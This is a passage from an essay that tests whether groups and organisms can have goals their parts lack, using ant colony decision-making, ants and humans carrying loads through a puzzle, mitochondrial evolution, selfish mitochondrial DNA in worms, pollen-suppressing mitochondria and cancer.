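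The scouts may not need to vary their wait at all. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) show that a model can reproduce the colonies' behaviour if each scout recruits to any nest above a certain quality and otherwise keeps searching. In *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues (2015) model colonies in which the ants' thresholds differ.

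If ten ants have thresholds from 1 to 10 and the available nests have qualities of 7, 5 and 3, seven ants would accept the best nest, five the second and three the worst, so the colony can rank all three. No single ant can, because a threshold only sorts nests into acceptable and unacceptable. The ant with a threshold of 2 would accept any of them, and the ant with a threshold of 9 would accept none. Removing the worst nest does not change how many ants would accept the other two, so a colony like this would ignore a decoy. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* describes a similar simulation, in which a third, inferior option affected the choices of some units but not the collective's preference between the other two.

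A model shows only that the ants need not compare nests. *Temnothorax* workers can compare them, and some in a real colony visit more than one site. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reports a direct test. The experimenters fitted ants with radio tags and put automatic doors on a good nest and a poor one, so that an ant that had entered one could not enter the other. The colonies still moved quickly and chose accurately. They had therefore compared the two nests even though no ant could see both, which is better evidence for a colony-level preference than the decoy experiments provide.

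Groups are not guaranteed to be immune to irrelevant options, though. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) models groups whose members recruit one another. In the model, the recruitment strength that gives the best choices depends on the number of options, so a group tuned to two options may change its preferences when it has five. The colonies resisted the decoy because of how these ants gather and share information, and other groups may not.

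### Hard choices and easy ones

Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) tested accuracy, which is different from consistency, in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*. They offered lone ants and colonies a choice between a dark nest and a brighter one, and varied the brightness of the second. The choice was easy when the second nest was brightly lit and hard when it was only slightly brighter than the first. Both ants and colonies chose better as the difference grew. Colonies did better than lone ants when the difference was small, but worse when it was large.

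Takao Sasaki attributes the colonies' success to the fact that many ants have to "vote" for a site, so one ant's mistake cannot mislead them all, National Geographic reports in *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices*. Voting alone would not explain why single ants do better on easy choices, because a colony that only counted independent votes should win on those too. If 15 ants voted independently and each had a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 79 percent of the time. If each had a 95 percent chance, the majority would almost never be wrong.

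But the ants' votes are not independent, because recruits go where other ants lead them. Sasaki and his co-authors argue that this feedback amplifies small differences between nests but can also commit a colony to the worse nest if that nest gains an early lead, as in the example of the scout that arrives half an hour early. A lone ant that has seen both a dark nest and a brightly lit one does not face this risk. Such mistakes also belong to the colony, in the sense that they come from how the ants interact and most of the ants would not make them alone.

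Decision times differ too. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, lone ants take longer to move when two nests are similar than when they differ, but colonies take less time. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) describes two models that help explain this. In one, the chooser compares the options directly, which slows it down. In the other, support for each option builds up separately and the first to reach a threshold wins, so a colony with two good nests can decide sooner because support for either one may reach the threshold early.

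Clonal raider ants, *Ooceraea biroi*, leave their nest when the ground gets too warm. Gal and Kronauer report in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies* (2022) that larger colonies leave at higher temperatures. In their model, nearby ants excite one another to leave while the colony as a whole holds them back, so the temperature at which an ant leaves depends partly on how many others are with her. Avoiding heat is still presumably good for each ant as well as for the colony.

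A colony's preferences can also change with experience. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes 26 colonies that had to choose between nests that differed only in entrance size. Ten of these colonies chose a small entrance over a dark interior before this experience, and 17 did afterwards. The result doesn't show whether the change was in the colony's organisation or in its individual ants, which can learn.

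### Carrying a load through a maze

Longhorn crazy ants, *Paratrechina longicornis*, are about 3 millimetres long and carry large pieces of food home together. Because people also carry large loads in groups, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave both species the same puzzle at different scales. Solvers had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The obvious move, pushing the long end of the T into the first slit, does not work. The ants mistook the load for food, and their nest lay beyond the last slit.

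In some of the human groups, the experimenters banned speech and gestures and covered the participants' mouths and eyes, so they could communicate only by pulling, much as the ants do. The group sizes below come from the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), and the approximate success rates come from Marco Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*.

| Solver | Number in group | Success |
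|---|---|---|
| Lone ant | 1 | Very few ever solved it |
| Small group of ants | About 7 | About half solved it eventually |
| Large group of ants | About 80 | All solved it eventually |
| Lone person | 1 | 60% in fewer than 13 attempts |
| People who could not talk | 6 to 9, or 26 | 17% in fewer than 13 attempts |
| People who could talk | 6 to 9, or 26 | 75% in fewer than 13 attempts |

The figures for ants and people measure different things, so they are comparable only within each species. On average people did better than ants, and only the best groups of ants beat the worst groups of people. But only ants improved greatly in larger groups. The paper describes the groups of people who talked as marginally better than individuals, while the laboratory's page, *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, says they did about as well as their average member.

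Larger groups of ants seem to do better because they keep the load moving in one direction for longer. An ant who takes hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is moving at the point where she holds it. In a group of 7, a newcomer supplies roughly a seventh of the pull and can easily turn the load. In a group of 80, she supplies about an eightieth, so the load keeps its direction unless many ants turn at once. When a large group hits a wall, the load slides along it until it reaches an opening. Small groups wander almost at random and get stuck in dead ends. When each ant in a computer simulation followed these rules, the results closely matched the real groups.

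Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence an emergent short-term memory. An ant holding the load carries some information about its direction, since she is pulling that way, but she would not keep to that direction without the others. Similarly, each logic gate in the heater's latch holds its value only while the other does. The number of ants may not fully explain the persistence, because ants in larger groups in the simulation also follow the load's movement more readily. Some of the extra persistence there therefore comes from a change in how each ant behaves.

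In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, says that collective motion alone would leave a load stuck in a cul-de-sac, and that individual ants who know the way free it. But this knowledge does not explain everything the group does. Ants that meet an obstacle start to swing the load from side to side, which helps them get round it. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) finds that a model in which every ant knows the direction of the nest and the load follows their average effort cannot produce this swinging.

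Silent groups of people also chose differently from their members, but less usefully. They quickly settled on the most obvious move, which was usually wrong. Feinerman told the Taipei Times (2025) that this happens even when 80 percent of a group know the right answer. People seem to pull in the direction they expect others to choose. The group can then try a move that most of its members think is wrong, much as Pettit's workers adopt a project that all of them reject. But the group and its members still share the goal of getting the load out.

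### What would show a goal foreign to the members

The ants, too, share their group's goal, since each one who takes hold of the load first pulls it towards the nest. In the nest experiments, Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010) point out in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* that a single worker can make the decision if she has access to all the options. Colonies and workers both look for a good nest, but they differ in how consistently and accurately they choose one. The experiments therefore support the claim that a whole can have a preference or a memory that its parts lack, but not the stronger claim about goals in steps 4 and 5 of the argument.

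*Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* (Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman, 2025) describes what may be the closest case to a foreign goal. While some longhorn crazy ants carry a large piece of food, others remove small debris from the route ahead, and the food gets home sooner. An ant can start clearing without having met the food, because she responds to chemical marks that other ants leave. Dijkstra (2025) quotes a statement that the result looks planned "even though no single ant is doing the planning".

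The ants that clear the path may not know what it is for, but the carriers have met the food and pull it towards the nest, so "bring the food home" fails the test for a foreign goal. "Keep the path ahead of the food clear" is a better candidate, because the clearing ants may have no information about the food and the carriers do not need to know about the debris. But the rule "remove debris near a chemical mark" might explain the clearing just as well. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by moving the food to a new route while leaving the old marks in place. If the colony soon cleared the new route and abandoned the old one, it would be correcting for a change. The experimenter would then have to block the marks and see whether the ants found another way to keep the path clear, because a group with a goal must be able to reach the same result by different means as well as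 from different starting points.

A stronger test would check whether a group's apparent goal can conflict with what its members want. Suppose colonies consistently moved into a kind of nest that lone workers consistently refused when free to inspect every option. That result alone could reflect a mistake, like the colonies' errors on easy choices. The evidence for a goal would be much stronger if colonies kept reaching that kind of nest after experimenters moved it, disguised its usual cues or removed the scouts who had found it. Showing that no ant represented the goal would take a further step. For example, experimenters could use doors to control what each ant can learn, then check whether they could tell from any one ant's behaviour which nest the colony was heading for.

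It would also help to study groups other than ant colonies. The ants in a colony are sisters with largely shared interests, and natural selection has favoured workers whose behaviour serves the colony. This makes colonies convenient for studying how a group chooses, but also unlikely to pursue something their members would turn down.

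## Whether the aims of cells and organelles are fixed

Ant workers serve their colony partly because they are sisters, but a mitochondrion has no such kinship with the cell it lives in. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that made ATP for their own use until some began to live inside another cell about two billion years ago. The steadiness of aim assumed in step 1 of the argument therefore evolved, and biologists know a fair amount about what produced it and what can undo it.

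### How a bacterium became a part

Free-living relatives of mitochondria typically have thousands of genes. Human mitochondrial DNA has 37, and only 13 code for proteins. Many of the ancestor's other genes disappeared, and some moved to the nucleus, which now supplies most of the thousand or so kinds of protein a mitochondrion needs. McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, describes this as a transfer of abilities from the part to the whole. Mitochondria in a test tube can still make ATP for a while but cannot build more mitochondria.

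The nucleus also largely controls how fast mitochondria multiply. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* gives the example of muscle cells, whose mitochondrial content varies greatly with how active the animal is.

Most animals inherit their mitochondria almost entirely from their mothers. If both parents supplied them, two unrelated lines would compete in every fertilised egg, and the one that copied itself faster could replace the other even if it made less ATP. When only mothers supply them, a harmful line can't spread to other families, and it lasts only as long as the females that carry it keep having daughters.

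Cells also destroy defective mitochondria, a process called mitophagy. Mitochondria constantly merge and divide, and according to *Mitochondrial Quality Control Mechanisms and the PHB (Prohibitin) Complex*, division lets a cell separate the damaged ones so it can break them down.

### Fitness moves from the parts to the whole

According to the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod, independent organisms become parts of a larger whole through a transfer of fitness to that whole. In *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life* (2007), he applies this idea to genes, cells, cells within cells, multicellular organisms and societies. It is easiest to follow in green algae, whose single-celled and multicellular species are close relatives.

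Suppose that a cell's fitness is its chance of surviving, *v*, multiplied by its rate of reproduction, *b*. A single-celled alga has to swim to survive and divide to reproduce, and effort spent on one is lost to the other. Now suppose that a group's fitness *W* is the average survival of its cells multiplied by their average reproduction. By the definition of covariance,

*W* = (average of *vb*) − Cov(*v*, *b*).

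The average of *vb* is the average fitness of the individual cells. If cells that are good at surviving are bad at reproducing, the covariance is negative and the group is fitter than its average cell. Two generalists that each score 0.4 for survival and 0.4 for reproduction have a fitness of 0.16 each, and so does the pair. Suppose instead that one cell scores 1 for survival and 0 for reproduction, and the other scores the reverse. Each would have a fitness of zero alone, but the pair has a fitness of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Volvox carteri* is close to this extreme, with about 2,000 small cells that swim and never divide and about 16 large ones that reproduce.

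The arithmetic assumes that a group's survival and reproduction are simple averages, which will be only roughly true of real groups. "Transfer" also makes the swimming cells sound more self-sacrificing than they are, because they are clones of the cells that reproduce and their genes still reach the next generation. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* reports that multicellular life whose cells can no longer return to living alone has evolved only in groups that form by cell division, where all the cells are clones. The nucleus and the mitochondria are not clones of each other, and they share an interest mainly because both are passed on in the same egg.

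Peter Godfrey-Smith asks whether the parts can still evolve on their own. Natural selection acts on a population only if its members vary, their offspring resemble them, and their differences affect how many offspring they leave. A whole can weaken each of these conditions among its parts, which Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinization. An animal starts from one cell, so its cells begin almost identical. In many animals, the cells that will become eggs and sperm separate from the rest early, and which cells do so depends largely on their position in the embryo. A skin cell that divides faster than its neighbours still passes nothing on to the animal's offspring.

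This supports step 1 better than the observation that mitochondria keep making ATP. Parts are reliable to the extent that a part that did something else would leave no line of descendants. But Godfrey-Smith's conditions can be met to different degrees, and a whole seldom removes them completely. Skin cells, for example, still vary, pass their mutations to the cells they produce, and divide at different rates.

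### Whether parts get simpler

If wholes take over what their parts used to do, the parts should end up with less inside them. In *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity*, McShea (2002) tested this by counting the types of part in cells, using published electron micrographs and descriptions. Some parts float free inside the cell, some (such as the junctions between cells) differ from their surroundings in composition, and some (such as the temporary arms of an amoeba) differ only in shape. What counts as a part is not always obvious, so he made a narrow count and then widened it in steps. The table gives the average number of part types per cell, with the number of cells in each sample in brackets. Protists are free-living single cells with a nucleus. Choanoflagellates are the relatives of animals, and green algae are the relatives of land plants.

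| What counts as a part | Animal cells (30) | Choanoflagellates (5) | Land plant cells (18) | Green algae (10) | Protists (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-floating parts | 0.36 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| Also parts that differ in composition | 1.50 | 2.80 | 2.22 | 3.51 | 3.73 |
| Also parts that differ in shape | 2.39 | 3.98 | 2.22 | 3.51 | 4.55 |
| Also doubtful cases | 2.77 | 4.60 | 2.44 | 3.90 | 5.54 |

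Animal cells have half as many types of parts as protists on the broadest count. The counts are low because McShea assumed that every cell had certain standard parts, including mitochondria, unless a description indicated otherwise, and counted only additional parts. The differences are statistically significant in all but one comparison. When only free-floating parts were counted, the five choanoflagellates had none, fewer than the animal cells.

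I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

A protist is an entire organism, so someone describing one may list its parts more fully than someone describing a single sponge cell. McShea also admits that there is no positive evidence yet for his explanation that selection for economy removes machinery a specialised cell no longer uses. He suggests that making parts more like machines also protects the whole, because parts that can act independently are dangerous to it.

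Levin disagrees, arguing that cells kept their flexibility when they became parts of bodies and now use it for larger ends. McShea's counts can't settle this because they cover structures, not behaviour. The newt cells that bent round to form a kidney tubule did something unusual, however few types of part they contained. The counts are decent evidence that cells in bodies are simpler, but only weak evidence that each does one fixed thing.

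### A deletion that spreads by harming its worm

Some laboratory strains of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* carry a defective form of mitochondrial DNA called *uaDf5*. It lacks about 3,100 base pairs, including all or part of four genes for proteins and seven for other molecules that the mitochondrion needs to build proteins. Each worm has both normal and defective copies, and on average about 60 percent are defective.

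*Regulation of Mitochondrial Genome Inheritance by Autophagy and Ubiquitin-Proteasome System* takes the stable level of *uaDf5* as a sign that the deletion has no copying advantage. In *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020) found that two opposing trends underlie the stable average and measured each separately.

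To see what happens inside worms, they kept 30 families apart so that worms from different families could not compete. The defective share was lower in embryos than in their parents, but it rose as the young grew and ended higher, on average, than in the parents. The advantage shrank as the defective share increased, and disappeared at around 75 to 80 percent.

When carriers competed with normal worms on the same plates for ten generations, the proportion of carriers fell in all eight populations. Carriers use less oxygen, have fewer young and develop more slowly, so normal worms outbreed them. In populations made up only of carriers, the defective share stayed near 60 percent.

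Gitschlag and colleagues propose that the two kinds of selection balance at about that level. The balance seems to hold only when every worm in the population carries the deletion, since the carriers' share of the population fell once normal worms were present.

Other experiments nearly eliminate competition between worms by breeding each generation from a single worm, so that a weak worm doesn't have to outbreed others. *Friend turned foe* describes a different deletion, which arose in an experiment of this type and reached 81.7 percent of the mitochondrial DNA in its line, although it cut the worms' overall fitness by 40 percent. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* follows another deletion that stayed above 80 percent for more than 250 generations. Harmful deletions also occur outside the laboratory. Clark, Howe and colleagues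 (2012), in *Selfish Little Circles*, studied one that is widespread in wild populations of a related worm.

Mitophagy appears to limit *uaDf5* in the worm. When researchers deleted a gene involved in mitophagy, the share of *uaDf5* went up. But the worm's own repair systems also help *uaDf5*. *Homeostatic Responses Regulate Selfish Mitochondrial Genome Dynamics in C. elegans* (Gitschlag, Kirby and colleagues, 2016) found that the damage triggers a stress response that protects the defective DNA from mitophagy.

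Calling the mitochondria themselves selfish is imprecise here. Mitochondria merge and divide, so Gitschlag and colleagues tracked the DNA rather than the organelles. No molecule follows a new rule either, since the worm's enzymes copy the defective circle of DNA much as they copy a normal one. Over the generations, the mix of circles available to copy changes, which changes how much the mitochondria contribute to the worm. Step 1 is therefore true of the mitochondria's chemistry but not of their function.

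### Mitochondria that stop plants making pollen

In many plant species, some individuals make seeds but no working pollen because of genes in their mitochondria. Mitochondria are usually inherited through seeds, not pollen, so the resources a plant uses to make pollen do little to pass them on.

Suppose a plant makes 100 seeds of its own, and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. Its mitochondria get into only the first 100. If a mitochondrial gene stops the plant from making pollen, and the resources saved allow 10 more seeds, the mitochondria get into 110. A gene in the nucleus has an even chance of entering each seed the plant mothers or fathers, so its expected number of copies falls from 100 to 55. A nuclear gene that stopped the pollen would leave as many copies as before only if the plant made twice as many seeds of its own.

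So the same change benefits one part of the plant and harms another. Selection then favours nuclear genes that restore the pollen, and biologists have found such genes in many species. The mitochondria in a sterile plant's leaves usually still make ATP normally, so they have not broken down as they would under cyanide. On the selected-effects theory, stopping pollen could count as the mitochondrial gene's function, because earlier copies of the gene spread by doing so.

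*A battle for transmission* describes the animal version, known as the mother's curse. A mitochondrial variant that harms only males can become common because males don't pass mitochondria on. Researchers have reported cases in fruit flies and in a human population in Canada.

These cases undermine the idea that inheritance through one parent makes mitochondria safe. Such inheritance prevents competition between the mother's and father's mitochondria, but it also removes any selection on mitochondria for their effects in males.

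### Cells that multiply at the body's cost

An animal's cells must remain able to divide, because its body constantly needs new skin, blood and gut lining. According to McShea, this is why bodies remain vulnerable to cancer. A mutated cell that divides when it should not leaves more copies of itself, the copies inherit the mutation, and further mutations among them can spread in the same way. Godfrey-Smith's conditions then hold again inside the body.

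Bodies have many defences against cancer. Cells with damaged DNA often stop dividing or destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that do neither. Natural selection favours these defences because animals that die young of cancer leave fewer offspring.

The *uaDf5* deletion passes through eggs and can go on evolving for hundreds of generations, whereas almost every tumour dies with its host. (One exception is a tumour that dogs transmit to each other when they mate.) A tumour can therefore evolve to grow better only within its host's lifetime, and the next patient's cancer starts again from normal cells.

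That account puts the cause in a cell's genes, whereas Levin's account, in which a cancer cell's concerns shrink back to the cell itself, gives more weight to communication between cells. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested whether the electrical state of the surrounding body matters. They gave tadpoles human oncogenes, which are genes that can drive cancer, including a mutant *KRAS*. The tadpoles developed tumour-like structures whose cells multiplied too much, had enlarged nuclei and attracted white blood cells. The experimenters then added ion channels that make cells more negative inside, at sites far from where the structures formed. Significantly fewer structures appeared, although the tadpoles still had the oncogenes.

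*Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* extended this with light-sensitive channels and pumps. The cells in the tumour-like structures are less negative inside than their neighbours, and by changing the voltage with light, the experimenters could remove structures that had already formed.

This is good evidence that an oncogene does not by itself fix what a cell does. It is less clear whether the treated cells took up the body's goal again. They may follow a rule that makes them multiply when the oncogene is active and the electrical conditions allow it. The experiments were also done in tadpoles, and the treatment made the structures less common but did not prevent all of them. A 2026 review of the electrical properties of tumours, *Cancer*, treats abnormal voltage as a consequence of cancer signalling that can also be a cause in certain contexts.

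Another of Levin's examples fits poorly with the picture of single cells breaking away. In some frog experiments, normal pigment cells turned into something like melanoma, a skin cancer. Chance determined which animals were affected, but within each animal, either all the pigment cells changed or none did. Levin argues from this that cells can decide as a group. If he is right, some cancer-like behaviour comes from cells acting together, and loss of contact between them can't be the whole explanation.

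### A useful way of talking, or a real aim

Biologists often work out what a selfish gene will do by asking what they would do in its place. Someone who imagines being a mitochondrion in a flower, for example, can see that pollen is no use to it. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes using agent language as a helpful heuristic from claiming that organisms really are agents. The heuristic can lead to the right answer whether or not that claim is true.

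Okasha applies the distinction to whole organisms, but it matters at least as much for organelles. In the plant example, imagining a self-interested mitochondrion gives the same answer as counting seeds, which does not require attributing aims to anything. The heuristic works because selection tends to preserve whatever copied itself best, and such things look as if they had tried to copy themselves.

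The worm experiments allow a more direct test, because something with a goal should turn to other means when the usual ones fail. Gitschlag and colleagues raised some worms on food a hundred times more dilute than normal, and gave others a mutation that removed DAF-16, a protein that helps worms withstand hunger and other stress. Either change weakened the advantage of the *uaDf5* deletion inside the worm, and the deletion did not spread by other means. It spreads when food is plentiful and the worm has DAF-16, and mostly fails to otherwise, as one would expect of something without aims.

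A defender could answer that a longer experiment might give a different result, since new mutations that spread on a poor diet could arise. But the flexibility would then belong to the evolving population of DNA molecules, and no single molecule would have changed its means.

Levin would resist the distinction between gaining and wanting, since he judges a description by whether it improves prediction and control. "The mitochondria gain by stopping the pollen" does well by that standard. It is less clear what "the mitochondria want to stop the pollen" adds, because every prediction in the example came from the number of seeds.

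Okasha also thinks that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if its traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they contribute to the same overall goal. This is a problem for the view that only wholes have goals. If a plant's mitochondria suppress its pollen while its nucleus restores it, no single goal accounts for both. Saying that the plant has the goal and the mitochondria interfere with it treats the nucleus's goal as the plant's. In most organisms the conflict is small enough to ignore, largely because of how their parts are inherited and policed.

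### How far down "fixed" holds

Iron atoms of the same isotope are identical apart from their current state, and they do not reproduce, so no lineage of them can spread at the expense of the enzymes that contain them. The description "always does the same thing" is strictly true of atoms, and nothing in the cell has to enforce it.

Among the cell's other parts, what matters is whether a part has heritable differences of its own, not how large it is. A ribosome, which builds proteins, is far larger than an atom but does not copy itself. The cell makes each ribosome from instructions in its genes, and a faulty ribosome has no descendants to inherit the fault. Mitochondria carry their own DNA, which the cell copies repeatedly, so their faults can spread. Some stretches of DNA in the nucleus can also spread by inserting extra copies of themselves elsewhere, though they are much smaller than a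 mitochondrion.

The aims of mitochondria can therefore be called fixed only while selection between organisms and policing inside them suppress faulty lines. The argument can treat the runner's mitochondria as constant over the minute or so it takes her to catch her train, but less safely over her lifetime. In old age, single muscle fibres can fill up with copies of mitochondrial DNA that share the same deletion, and those fibres lose much of their ability to make ATP with oxygen.
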